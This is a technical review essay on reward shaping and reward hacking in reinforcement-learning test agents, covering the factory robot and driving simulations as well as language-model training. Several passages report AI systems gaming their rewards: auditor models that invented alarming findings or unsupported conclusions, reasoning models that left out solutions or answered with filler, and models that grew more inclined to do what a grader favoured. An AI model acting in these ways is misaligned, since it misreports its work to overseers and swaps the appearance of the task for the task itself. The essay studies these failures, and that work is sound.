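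Potential-based shaping has no effect on a language model trained with GRPO when each output gets one total reward and there is no discounting. All outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so they start from the same state, s₀. Shaping therefore adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each output's total reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. For example, eight failed tests that earned equal rewards before shaping still earn equal rewards after it. Partial credit that changes the advantages in this setting therefore cannot be potential-based in this sense, and the theorem does not cover it. Methods that learn to estimate the value of individual steps can still benefit from the earlier rewards that shaping provides.

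There is less evidence from large problems than from grids. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They compared a basic reward with two shaped versions that encouraged an upright posture, a certain body height and symmetrical joints. One version rewarded these qualities directly at each step, and the other rewarded improvements in them, as a potential. The potential-based version gave only a marginal gain in learning speed, but it tolerated changes in the size of the shaping rewards much better, which made it easier to tune. This is roughly what the theory suggests, since doubling a potential does not change which policy is best, whereas doubling a direct bonus may.

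The same team deliberately departed from the theorem, giving up strict invariance. They found that the factor γ in the shaping formula made learning unstable, so they set it to 1 there while keeping a discount factor of 0.99 for the returns. In the approach-and-retreat loop, the tester would earn 1 for the approach and lose 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so each round trip would gain 0.01. Even an endless loop would earn only about 0.5 in total. That is far too little to outweigh a fault worth 100, but it might outweigh a reward of 1 that the tester seldom gets.

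Other departures are harder to notice. Designers often cannot express their advice as a score for states, so a method published in 2015 learned a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent was training. Its developers claimed that the optimal policy would not change if the learned potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this was wrong. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it does not shift the values of all actions equally. The agent therefore has to correct for the potential's current value whenever it chooses an action, even if the potential started at zero. The method also trains the potential until the shaping reward equals the advice, so the agent ends up receiving the advice as a plain bonus.

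The original experiments used only good advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down when the goal was in the bottom right corner. Since the advice agreed with the goal, nobody saw that bad advice could change the result. When Behboudian and colleagues added the missing correction, advice no longer changed the optimal policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning either. They proposed a method that steers the agent's choices directly at first and gradually reduces that influence to zero. Their experience suggests running at least one trial with deliberately misleading advice when shaping a testing agent's reward.

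### When the original reward is faulty

Potential-based shaping preserves the behavior that was optimal under the original reward, even if that behavior is a mistake. For example, if the simulated ticket machine has a bug that the real one lacks, a well-chosen potential will help the tester find that bug sooner.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small experiment designed to make this happen. A cleaning robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four units of dirt and one bin. It can move in four directions, vacuum up dirt or cover it with a rug. It carries at most one unit at a time, and an episode lasts 40 steps. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Covering dirt and picking it up both raise the count by one, but the true objective is to deliver dirt to the bin. The robot's training reward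 is the change in the sensor's count, plus potential-based shaping that scores how close the robot is to the next dirt or, when it is carrying some, to the bin.

Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every unit of dirt, and the other delivered as much as it could. Their average sensor readings were nearly the same, at 24.0 (the maximum) for the first and 23.9 for the second, even though the first made no deliveries and the second averaged 3.6.

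Osei then trained a small neural network for 500 episodes on a single layout. Its final policy reached a sensor reading of 23 without delivering anything. The reading starts at 20 and the robot covered two units of dirt, so the third point must have come from dirt it picked up and never delivered. The shaping guided the robot towards the bin when it was carrying dirt, but the sensor added no reward for completing the delivery.

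To fix this, Osei subtracted a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and again if it was still carrying dirt at the end. These two events account for the whole gap between the sensor and the true objective. Each unit that the sensor stops seeing is covered, delivered or still in the robot at the end, so in every episode

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{penalised events}.$$

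If a designer stopped the robot from causing more than K penalised events, the number of deliveries could not fall more than K below the sensor gain. Osei derives this bound but trained the robot with the penalty instead. The new policy again reached a reading of 23, this time with two deliveries and no covered dirt. Osei describes it as free of both exploits, but the paper also lists one penalised event for this run. As no dirt was covered, the robot must have been carrying an undelivered unit when time ran out, perhaps only because it was slow.

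Besides the penalty, the second robot had longer training, at 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of memory during training and the robot began returning to its old behaviour, so the penalty alone was evidently not enough. The results come from one layout, and the exact equation depends on knowing every exploit in advance, which is rarely possible for someone designing a test reward.

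### How close a proxy has to be

Osei borrows the distinction between a proxy and a true reward from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which defines reward hacking formally. Under this definition, a proxy is *hackable* if the agent could raise the expected proxy return and lower the expected true return by switching from one policy to another, and *unhackable* otherwise.

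Their main result is close to an impossibility theorem. If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be paired with a reward that rates all policies the same. This is because expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. By adjusting its probabilities slightly, the agent can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Two weighted sums can agree on every such shift only if they are the same up to scale and a constant. With a short, finite list of policies, there are fewer shifts on which the sums can differ, and imperfect proxies can be unhackable.

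Suppose the true reward is the probability of finding a fault, and the proxy adds a bonus of 0.05 for each error message. A policy change that produces one more error message but lowers the chance of finding a fault by 0.01 raises the proxy by 0.04. With a bonus of 0.005, the same change would lower the proxy, but a change that produced three more error messages for the same loss would still raise it. A smaller bonus therefore reduces the number of changes that raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, but does not eliminate them. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it ranks all policies as the original reward does.

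A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training never makes that change. The approach bonus at γ = 0.99 is hackable because a tester that finds the fault one time in ten could get more reward by switching to the loop, yet the optimal policy under this bonus is still the intended one. In practice, the outcome depends on which of these changes the agent encounters, and in what order.

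### Are sparse rewards harder to game?

One response to these problems is to do without intermediate rewards. Yang and colleagues argue in their survey of language-model training that sparse rewards are harder to game because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that every shaping term adds something for the agent to exploit. Their classic example is a boat-racing game in which the agent received rewards for collecting items along the course as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The bicycle agent and the simulated worker who kept setting off the robot's emergency stop also exploited intermediate rewards.

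The argument is largely right if the terminal reward stays the same. Adding a bonus leaves every way to game the terminal reward in place and, unless the bonus is potential-based, may create new ones. But the terminal reward is usually also the largest, so an agent usually gains more by exploiting a flaw in it than a flaw in a bonus. Sparse rewards may also seem safe partly because agents earn too few of them to learn any behaviour, good or bad, and that protection would disappear as agents improve.

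A simple terminal reward can fail even without intermediate rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models as auditors that question a target model to uncover unwanted behaviour, which effectively makes them test-generation agents. Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that scored each investigation by itself. One measured how concerning the findings were. The other was binary and used targets whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour for the auditor to find. The auditors gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Similarly, in the simulated driving tests, pedestrians who walked into a stopped car satisfied the definition of a collision.

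Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditors raised too many false alarms. When these targets made up half of each batch, an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Both changes made the end-of-episode judgement more reliable without changing when the reward was given.

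Yang and colleagues note that sparse rewards can reinforce right answers reached for the wrong reasons, which feedback on each step can help prevent. But they warn that step rewards can teach a model to imitate the surface of careful reasoning, for example by inserting logical connectives. The survey also describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who traced much of the gaming of step rewards to adding them up. When they valued a step by the lowest reward still to come instead of the sum, gaming fell substantially. Under that rule, repeating a bonus adds nothing, so an agent would have no incentive to repeat the approach-and-retreat loop, even if the bonus stayed the same.

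The choice between intermediate and terminal rewards therefore depends more on which errors the designer can rule out than on how often the agent receives a reward. Reward farming requires a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly, and a designer can check for that on paper by adding up the rewards around a loop. A terminal reward fails when the check for a fault accepts something that is not a fault, and the designer cannot detect this through calculations with γ and Φ.

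### Why an agent may learn to seek reward in general

The exploits described so far are each specific to one environment. An agent that trains in many environments might instead learn a general habit of working out what earns reward and then doing it, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make such a trait more or less common. A trait can spread without being rewarded directly if it is correlated with success. Suppose four of the eight outputs in a GRPO group reason about how the grader will score them, and three of those four succeed, compared with one of the other four. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the advantages sum to +2 for the outputs with the trait and −2 for the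 rest. In a toy model, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the same effect for a trait that doesn't help earn the reward but is correlated with something that does. Another toy model, in the forum post *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that with enough variety it can dominate after training even if it was rare at first. Unlike an exploit that works in only one environment, reward-seeking helps in all of them.

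Tests on real models have given mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader favored one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

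## A case report: a simulated worker who provoked emergency stops instead of collisions

In a case study from car manufacturing, Huck and colleagues tested a mobile robot that delivers parts on a factory floor where people also walk. The robot's controller gets a worker's position from ceiling cameras, predicts where the worker will go and plans a path that avoids a collision. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot when someone enters the area they monitor. The researchers connected the real control code to a simulator and trained an agent to steer a simulated worker into a collision with the robot. At each step, the agent chose a turning rate and a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second.

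### The risk score and the two rewards

Each moment of the simulation had a risk score:

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 100\left(1 + \dfrac{v_H\,v_R}{v_{H,\max}\,v_{R,\max}}\right) & \text{in a collision} \\ e^{-d} & \text{without contact, while the robot moves} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here v_H and v_R are the speeds of the human and the robot, and d is the distance between them. A collision scores between 100 and 200, and a near miss scores at most 1. Walking into a stationary robot, or into a moving one from behind, did not count as a failure.

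The researchers turned this score into two alternative rewards. With the *accumulated reward*, the agent received the current risk at every step, so it maximised the sum. With the *maximum reward*, the agent received nothing until the last step, when it received the highest risk of the episode. Both agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, a third method moved the worker at random, avoiding only walls and other fixed obstacles.

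The worker and the robot started on crossing paths, facing each other, or with the robot behind the worker. The scanner's field had a radius of 1.25 or 2 metres, or there was no scanner. The three starting positions, three scanner settings and three methods made 27 configurations. Each ran with three random seeds, for a total of 81 runs of up to 20,000 episodes each. An episode ended when the robot reached its goal, after a collision that counted, or after 30 simulated seconds.

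### The stop-and-restart loop

With the accumulated reward, the worker often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger the scanner, and step back out so that the robot started again, repeating this until time ran out. The emergency stop earned nothing, because a stationary robot has a risk of zero. The reward came from being close to the robot while it was moving. Delaying the robot also kept it from reaching its goal, which would have ended the episode.

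In some cases the loop brought the simulations to a standstill. The researchers added a rule that ended an episode if the worker stayed in the scanner's field for a long time without a collision. This reduced the farming but did not stop it, perhaps because a worker who steps out quickly never triggers the rule. With the maximum reward, they found no gaming. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, a doctoral thesis that discusses the same study, slightly more cautiously calls the behaviour "virtually absent".

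The maximum-reward agent caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the accumulated-reward agent did so in 19. There were only nine set-ups, so the 27 comparisons presumably count each seed separately. Farming therefore made the accumulated-reward agent a worse tester, though still a useful one, at least once the extra rule was in place.

The researchers also sorted the collisions into nine types, or eight without a scanner, by criteria such as direction and speed. The table gives the number of types each method found and the average runtime in hours:

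| Start | Scanner | Types, maximum | Types, accumulated | Types, random | Hours, maximum | Hours, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | none | 8 | 8 | 8 | 34 | 48 |
| Crossing | 1.25 m | 6 | 7 | 5 | 34 | 42 |
| Crossing | 2 m | 8 | 6 | 7 | 26 | 48 |
| Facing | none | 8 | 8 | 8 | 53 | 65 |
| Facing | 1.25 m | 5 | 5 | 5 | 43 | 77 |
| Facing | 2 m | 7 | 6 | 6 | 28 | 49 |
| Robot behind | none | 8 | 8 | 8 | 37 | 53 |
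| Robot behind | 1.25 m | 7 | 6 | 5 | 35 | 78 |
| Robot behind | 2 m | 5 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 50 |

Across the six set-ups with a scanner, agents trained with the maximum reward produced 38 of the 54 possible types of collision, those trained with the accumulated reward produced 37, and random movement produced 35. The trained agents caused more collisions than random movement did, but of much the same kinds.

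The maximum reward cut runtimes by 19% to 61%. Huck and colleagues attribute the longer runs to farming, which is plausible because a looping worker uses the full 30 seconds. But runtimes still fell by 19% to 29% without a scanner, when this loop was impossible. Either the worker had other ways to prolong an episode, or the maximum-reward agent caused collisions sooner.

### Why farming won

Huck's explanation is that a collision gives a larger immediate reward but ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more. Whether farming risk scores is the better policy depends on the length of a time step and the discount factor, neither of which the study gives. Without discounting, farming yields more reward than the least valuable collision once the risk scores add up to more than 100. At an average risk of 0.5, that takes more than 200 steps, or about seven steps per second for 30 seconds.

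An average of 0.5 is generous, however. If d is in metres, it requires a worker 0.69 metres from a robot that never stops, and the scanner should normally have stopped the robot before then. The requirement is stricter if the worker stays at the edge of the scanner's field:

| Distance from a moving robot | Risk per step | Steps needed to reach 100 | Steps per second, over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
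| 0.69 m | 0.50 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 1.25 m | 0.29 | 349 | 11.6 |
| 2 m | 0.14 | 739 | 24.6 |

Time spent stationary raises these numbers further, and a collision at full speed, worth 200, doubles them. Discounting can rule out the explanation. At γ = 0.99, a risk of 1 at every step forever would be worth only 100, so a worker who could cause a collision immediately would never gain by looping instead. At γ = 0.999, 600 steps at an average risk of 0.5 are worth 226, more than any collision.

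Even where looping earns more reward than an immediate collision, looping first and colliding just before the episode ends earns more than either, as in the approach-and-retreat loop. The worker that Huck and colleagues describe kept looping until time ran out, which suggests that the agent had not learned to cause collisions reliably or could not observe the time.

The other explanation is that the loop is easier to learn. From the first episode, the simulated worker earns reward for coming close to the robot, whereas the controller and the scanner are there to prevent collisions. The loop may have begun as a series of failed attempts to cause a collision, each of which earned a small reward.

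Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues give a clearer example in a later study, *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). They tested a self-driving system in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an agent that could control the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather. The agent earned between 0 and 100 per step for closeness between the two cars, and 1,000,000 for a collision. Even at the highest rate, it would need 10,000 steps to earn as much from closeness as from one collision, so staying close without colliding was probably not the better policy.

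The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours each time. On a straight road and a right turn, it caused on average about twice as many collisions as random actions did. On a left turn, it did significantly worse than random. It learned to steer the front car back towards the tested car, which reduced the distance between them but seldom led to a collision. Random actions mostly sent the front car straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend, where it blocked the lane and the tested car ran into it. On the right turn, steering towards the tested car also left the front car stuck against obstacles, so the same reward helped there.

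One more experiment with the factory robot could help decide between the explanations. The two rewards differ in how they combine scores (a sum or a maximum) and in when the agent receives them (at every step or at the end). A third agent could receive the sum at the end. If it still looped, adding up the scores would be enough to cause the reward farming. If it did not loop, the frequent rewards probably made the loop so easy to learn.

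### The price of the maximum reward

The agent receives the maximum reward as a single number after up to 30 seconds and has to learn which movements earned it. The reward also depends on earlier states. If the worker narrowly missed the robot ten seconds ago and is now standing across the hall, the final reward will be at least as high as the value for that near miss, but the current positions and speeds don't show this.

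The best action can also depend on the rewards already earned. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which only the highest reward counts, and an agent that has already earned 6 chooses between two gambles. The first pays 12 or 0 and the second pays 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. The first gamble leaves the agent with 12 or 6, an average of 9, while the second leaves it with an average of 8, so it should choose the first. An agent that had earned nothing should choose the second, because the first would average only 6. Adding the highest reward so far to what the agent observes solves this problem.

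In the robot study the effect is probably small, since any collision scores at least 100 times as much as a near miss. For example, a worker might have a choice between coming close enough for a guaranteed score of 0.9 and trying for a collision. With no earlier score, trying for a collision is the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.9%. With an earlier score of 0.8, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

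A designer could avoid the delay by rewarding the agent each time it exceeds the episode's highest risk so far, with a reward equal to the increase. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the episode's maximum risk, and a second near miss at the same distance adds nothing. This is potential-based shaping of the maximum-risk reward, with the highest risk so far as the potential, so the agent would have to observe that value.

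Veviurko and colleagues also train agents on the reward at each step instead of waiting for the end of the episode. In one experiment, an agent had to steer a ball through a maze in which only some cells on the way to the goal gave a reward. Agents that maximised the highest single reward reached the goal even when only every fourth cell gave one, while agents that maximised the sum of rewards tended to learn worse solutions as the rewarded cells became sparser. On two tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck to a target, the maximum version of another standard algorithm succeeded and the summed version failed completely. So the maximum can be the easier objective to learn if the agent gets its feedback promptly.

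It doesn't prevent an agent from getting stuck, though. In an earlier experiment in his thesis, Huck used a tree search, which tries action sequences and explores the promising ones further, and rewarded it with the maximum risk. It had to find known hazards in six simulated robot cells, with ten runs in each. The search missed the hazard in one of the 60 runs, compared with seven for random sampling. In that run, the worker could reach around a safety mat from either side. A fast-moving part of the robot on the left could cause injury, but the search settled on the right, where the worker touched the slow base and the force stayed below the permitted limit.

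### Scoring reasoning by its worst step

Summed rewards cause a similar problem in language models that learn to reason. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, using a second model to score each step of a solution. When training added up the step scores, the models learned to describe how they would approach a problem, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where mistakes lowered the score. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

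Cheng and colleagues then valued each step by the lowest score still to come. The minimum suits reasoning, since a solution is only as good as its weakest step, but a test needs only one moment of failure, so testing calls for the maximum. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and accuracy rose to 49.3%.

Around step 270, however, the model began to answer with "Thank you" or with nothing at all. The scoring model gave these answers high scores because it reads from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. This eventually happened in every experiment that relied on the scoring model alone, since changing how scores are combined does not correct the scores themselves. When the researchers also checked the final answers to about a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and accuracy reached 53.3%.

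### One robot and other simulators

Huck and colleagues tested a single robot and do not claim that their findings hold generally. Their study shows that a testing agent can exploit a plausible risk score, and that changing the reward stopped this in this case. It cannot show how common the problem is. They report that it happened frequently with the accumulated reward, but they do not say in how many runs.

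*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, including a similar loop in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regrow. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

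Another account concerns an agent that, like a tester, makes tasks difficult for others. In a method called PAIRED, the agent designs environments for two learners and is rewarded with the difference between their scores, which should lead it to tasks that one learner can solve and the other cannot yet. In a robotics version, it changed the resistance of a joint while the learners were moving. It appeared to recognise which learner it was facing and made the task easier for one and much harder for the other, so the score gap grew without the tasks becoming more useful. The researchers never fully worked out how it told the learners apart. Dharna and colleagues selected their cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such behaviour occurs either.

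Results from a single system can also depend on how the researchers count failures. Giamattei and colleagues first repeated a 2023 study in which MORLOT, a reinforcement learning method, had found more violations of safety and driving requirements than random testing. The original code used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT but only measured distances for the random tester, so it missed many of the random tester's collisions. On the straight road, the random tester averaged 1.70 violations per run with the original setting and 6.20 with the sensors switched on, compared with 6.15 for MORLOT. MORLOT also wasted much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. Coming close to them earned a high reward, but MORLOT never caused such a collision in 60 runs.

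## Controlled comparisons in simulated driving and flight

The reward in adaptive stress testing has only a few parts, so researchers can remove or replace one and see how the agent responds. The method was first used on aircraft collision-avoidance software and later on self-driving cars, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. Few of the comparisons changed only one thing at a time. Even so, in these comparisons one agent found nothing without guidance, and others earned their terminal reward from failures no engineer could prevent.

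### How the search works

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) treats the simulator as a black box with three functions. The first resets it to a starting state. The second takes a disturbance from the agent, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading, and moves the simulation forward one step. This function then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the system has failed. The third reports whether the episode is over, either from a failure or because time has run out.

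The method needs the probability because some failure is nearly always within reach. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. The agent therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system fails} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time runs out first} \\ \log p(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

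Here p(a) is the probability of the disturbance a, and α and β are positive constants. The term d is the system's distance from failure at the end of the episode, for example the gap between a pedestrian and the car. Papers on the method are inconsistent about signs and some constants, and this version follows *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with γ = 1 the failure with the highest return is also the most likely one.

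Some applications do not always rank failures by likelihood. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) replaced log p(a) with −log(1 + M), where M is roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and the average one. Suppose one failure needs a single disturbance of three standard deviations, and another needs three disturbances of one standard deviation each. Under the normal distribution assumed in the paper, the second failure is about 20 times as likely. But the penalty is log 4 ≈ 1.4 for the first and 3 log 2 ≈ 2.1 for the second, so the agent gets a higher reward for the less likely failure.

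The search can also miss the most likely failure even when the reward is right. Julian and colleagues tested a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, with an agent that altered the pixels slightly. When the agent could choose only between the largest change in either direction, a tree search found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. When the agent could also leave the image unchanged, the search found a less likely failure, at −216. The more likely failure should still have been available, so "most likely failure" means only the most likely one that the search found.

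### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a failure takes 50 disturbances, each a thousandth as likely as no disturbance. Each disturbance lowers the reward by log 1000 ≈ 6.9 compared with doing nothing, for a total of 345. If α is 100, the agent earns more reward by letting the pedestrian walk normally until time runs out. If α is above 345, it earns more by causing the failure.

That assumes the agent is certain to cause a failure. If it causes one with probability q and incurs the penalty of 345 either way, trying is better than doing nothing only if qα > 345. With α = 1,000 it needs a 35% chance of success, and with α = 10,000 it needs only 3.5%. In the driving tests by Koren and colleagues, α was 10,000 and the failures carried penalties between 1.7 and 161, so a 1.6% chance was enough even for the failure with the largest penalty.

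If a failure is reachable and α is large enough, the distance term βd cannot change which trajectory is best, because it lowers the return only of trajectories that don't end in failure. The term is not potential-based shaping, because the score for closeness remains when the episode ends. But the agent receives that score only once per episode, so it gains nothing by approaching repeatedly, unlike the simulated worker in the factory.

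The distance term can still mislead an agent that succeeds only some of the time. Those driving tests used α = 10,000 and β = 1,000 per metre. With these values, a pedestrian who hits the car in 40% of episodes and otherwise ends up 10 metres away has an expected return of −0.6 × 20,000 = −12,000, while one who always stops half a metre short gets −10,500. Without the distance term, their returns would be −6,000 and −10,000. The term therefore favours a reliable near miss over a 40% chance of a collision, although the best trajectory is the same with or without it.

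### Removing the distance term

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested what happens without this guidance. In their simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross. At each step, the agent chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The researchers compared deep reinforcement learning, a tree search, and go-explore, an algorithm built for problems with very sparse rewards. Each ran for 100 iterations.

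| Scenario | Distance term | Pedestrian's start, from the lane's centre | Maximum steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 4 m | 50 | found failures | found failures | found failures |
| Medium | no | 6 m | 50 | none | found failures | found failures |
| Hard | no | 6 m | 100 | none | none | found failures |

Deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the other two methods in the easy scenario, but it found none in the medium one. One reason is that the reward without the distance term is worse than no signal. Every episode that ends without a failure receives the same penalty α, so these episodes differ only in their penalties for disturbances. The agent therefore learns to make the pedestrian behave normally, which a competent car can handle. Raising α would not help until the agent had found its first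 failure.

The comparison between the easy and medium scenarios is flawed, though, because the researchers moved the pedestrian as well as removing the distance term, and from the easy starting point even average behaviour leads to a collision. A run from 6 metres with the distance term would have separated the two effects. The comparison between medium and hard is cleaner because the researchers only halved the length of each time step and doubled the number of steps, which was enough to make the tree search fail.

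Giamattei and colleagues replaced MORLOT's separate rewards for six requirements with a single objective, and its table of Q-values with a neural network. The new agent did better in the CARLA simulator, but because they made both changes at once, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the reward.

### Go-explore and the backward algorithm

Go-explore became known for setting records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player must complete several tasks before scoring anything. It keeps a pool of *cells*, which are situations it has reached, with the actions that led to each. In every round it picks a cell, returns to it by replaying those actions, and tries random actions from there. It adds any new situations to the pool. If it reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter route, it replaces the cell's old entry.

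A normal agent has to repeat a difficult approach from the beginning every time, and any random action may ruin it. Replaying removes that risk, but it works only if the simulator responds identically to identical actions. In the game, the algorithm could favour cells from later levels, but a crosswalk has no levels, so Koren and Kochenderfer favoured cells that the search had seldom visited or that had led to high returns. Since the agent could not observe the simulator's internal state, they identified each cell by its time step and a rounded version of the last action.

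The second phase, the *backward algorithm*, trains a neural network using a failure that the search has already found. Training starts a step or two before the end of the recorded episode. Once the network does as well as the recording, the starting point moves back a little, and this continues until the network can start from the beginning. The toy tester, acting at random, needed 4,096 episodes on average to find a fault that takes six particular actions. If it works backward from a recording and remembers each success, it has to find only one new action at each stage, which takes about four attempts, or 24 in total.

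The backward algorithm improved every solver's results in every scenario where the solver had found a failure. In the easy scenario, it brought the failures found by deep reinforcement learning and tree search close to the best possible return. But it ran for another 100 iterations with batches ten times as large, so some of the improvement may come from the extra simulation. Neither phase adds an intermediate reward, so the agent has no such bonus to exploit.

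### Failures that no car could avoid

Once the agent can reach failures reliably, the weak point becomes how failure is defined. In the first driving tests, Koren and colleagues found that the pedestrian was to blame in two of three scenarios, where the lowest-penalty way to cause a collision was for a pedestrian to turn towards the car. Only the third exposed a flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. That failure was also by far the most likely, with a penalty of 1.7.

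Corso and colleagues measured the problem in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. They set the search to find 25 failures, and in all 25 the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. The agent was following its reward, since a pedestrian walking a few metres towards a stationary car is much more likely than the events needed to make a careful car hit someone.

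Their first remedy rewards variety. When the agent finds a new failure, it receives a reward proportional to the average distance between that failure's path and the paths of the failures already found. With the same number of iterations, the search found 4 failures in which a car came too close to a pedestrian through its own fault, 15 that a pedestrian caused, and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. Ten of the 25 were of kinds that the search had not found with the plain reward.

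Yet 15 failures were still unavoidable, and the reward has no term that discourages them because it measures the shape of the path, not the cause of the failure. If the reward adds w for each metre of average difference, the agent earns an extra 2w by having a pedestrian take a 2-metre detour before walking into the same stopped car. The detour raises the total reward whenever its added likelihood penalty is less than 2w. Corso and colleagues did not check how many of the 15 differed only in this way. The agent must still cause a failure to collect the extra reward.

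The second remedy, mentioned at the start, counts a collision only if the car broke a set of driving rules for long enough. These rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, set a minimum safe distance based on the speeds of the car and the pedestrian and how hard the car can brake. When the distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond properly, for example by braking at no less than a stated rate.

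In a scenario with one pedestrian, the plain reward usually produced collisions in which the car was blameless. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the time. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers judged the results by the same rules that defined the reward, so a mistake in the rules would not have shown up.

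The researchers' own example suggests that sensor noise could become a new shortcut. In it, noise controlled by the agent causes the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping, and the car is clearly at fault under the rules. An agent that may no longer use a reckless pedestrian can instead mislead the car's sensors and collect the reward when the car responds badly. This is a valuable finding about a fragile car if the noise is realistic, but otherwise the agent has replaced one kind of unavoidable failure with another. Only the likelihood penalty discourages unrealistic noise, so the result depends on how accurately the designer has modelled the sensors.

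Partial credit creates another possible shortcut. Corso and colleagues replaced the distance term with one based on the fraction of improper driving, assuming that more improper driving makes a collision more likely. The printed formula penalises improper driving instead of rewarding it, presumably because of a misprint. With the intended sign, α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, the agent receives −9,000 if the car drives improperly throughout but hits nobody. Ignoring likelihood penalties, an agent that earns no partial credit, and so receives −10,000 for each failed attempt, would need a collision rate above 10% to do better.

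### Using a second aircraft system as a reference

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A test counted as a failure if it produced a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Because the agent could not see the software's internal state, it chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and these seeds determined how the pilots flew. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same encounter.

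The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 among three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. Many of the failures resembled the case of the pedestrian who walks into a stopped car. In one, a pilot suddenly dived towards another aircraft as the two were about to pass. In a more useful failure, each of three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then got the same instruction, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

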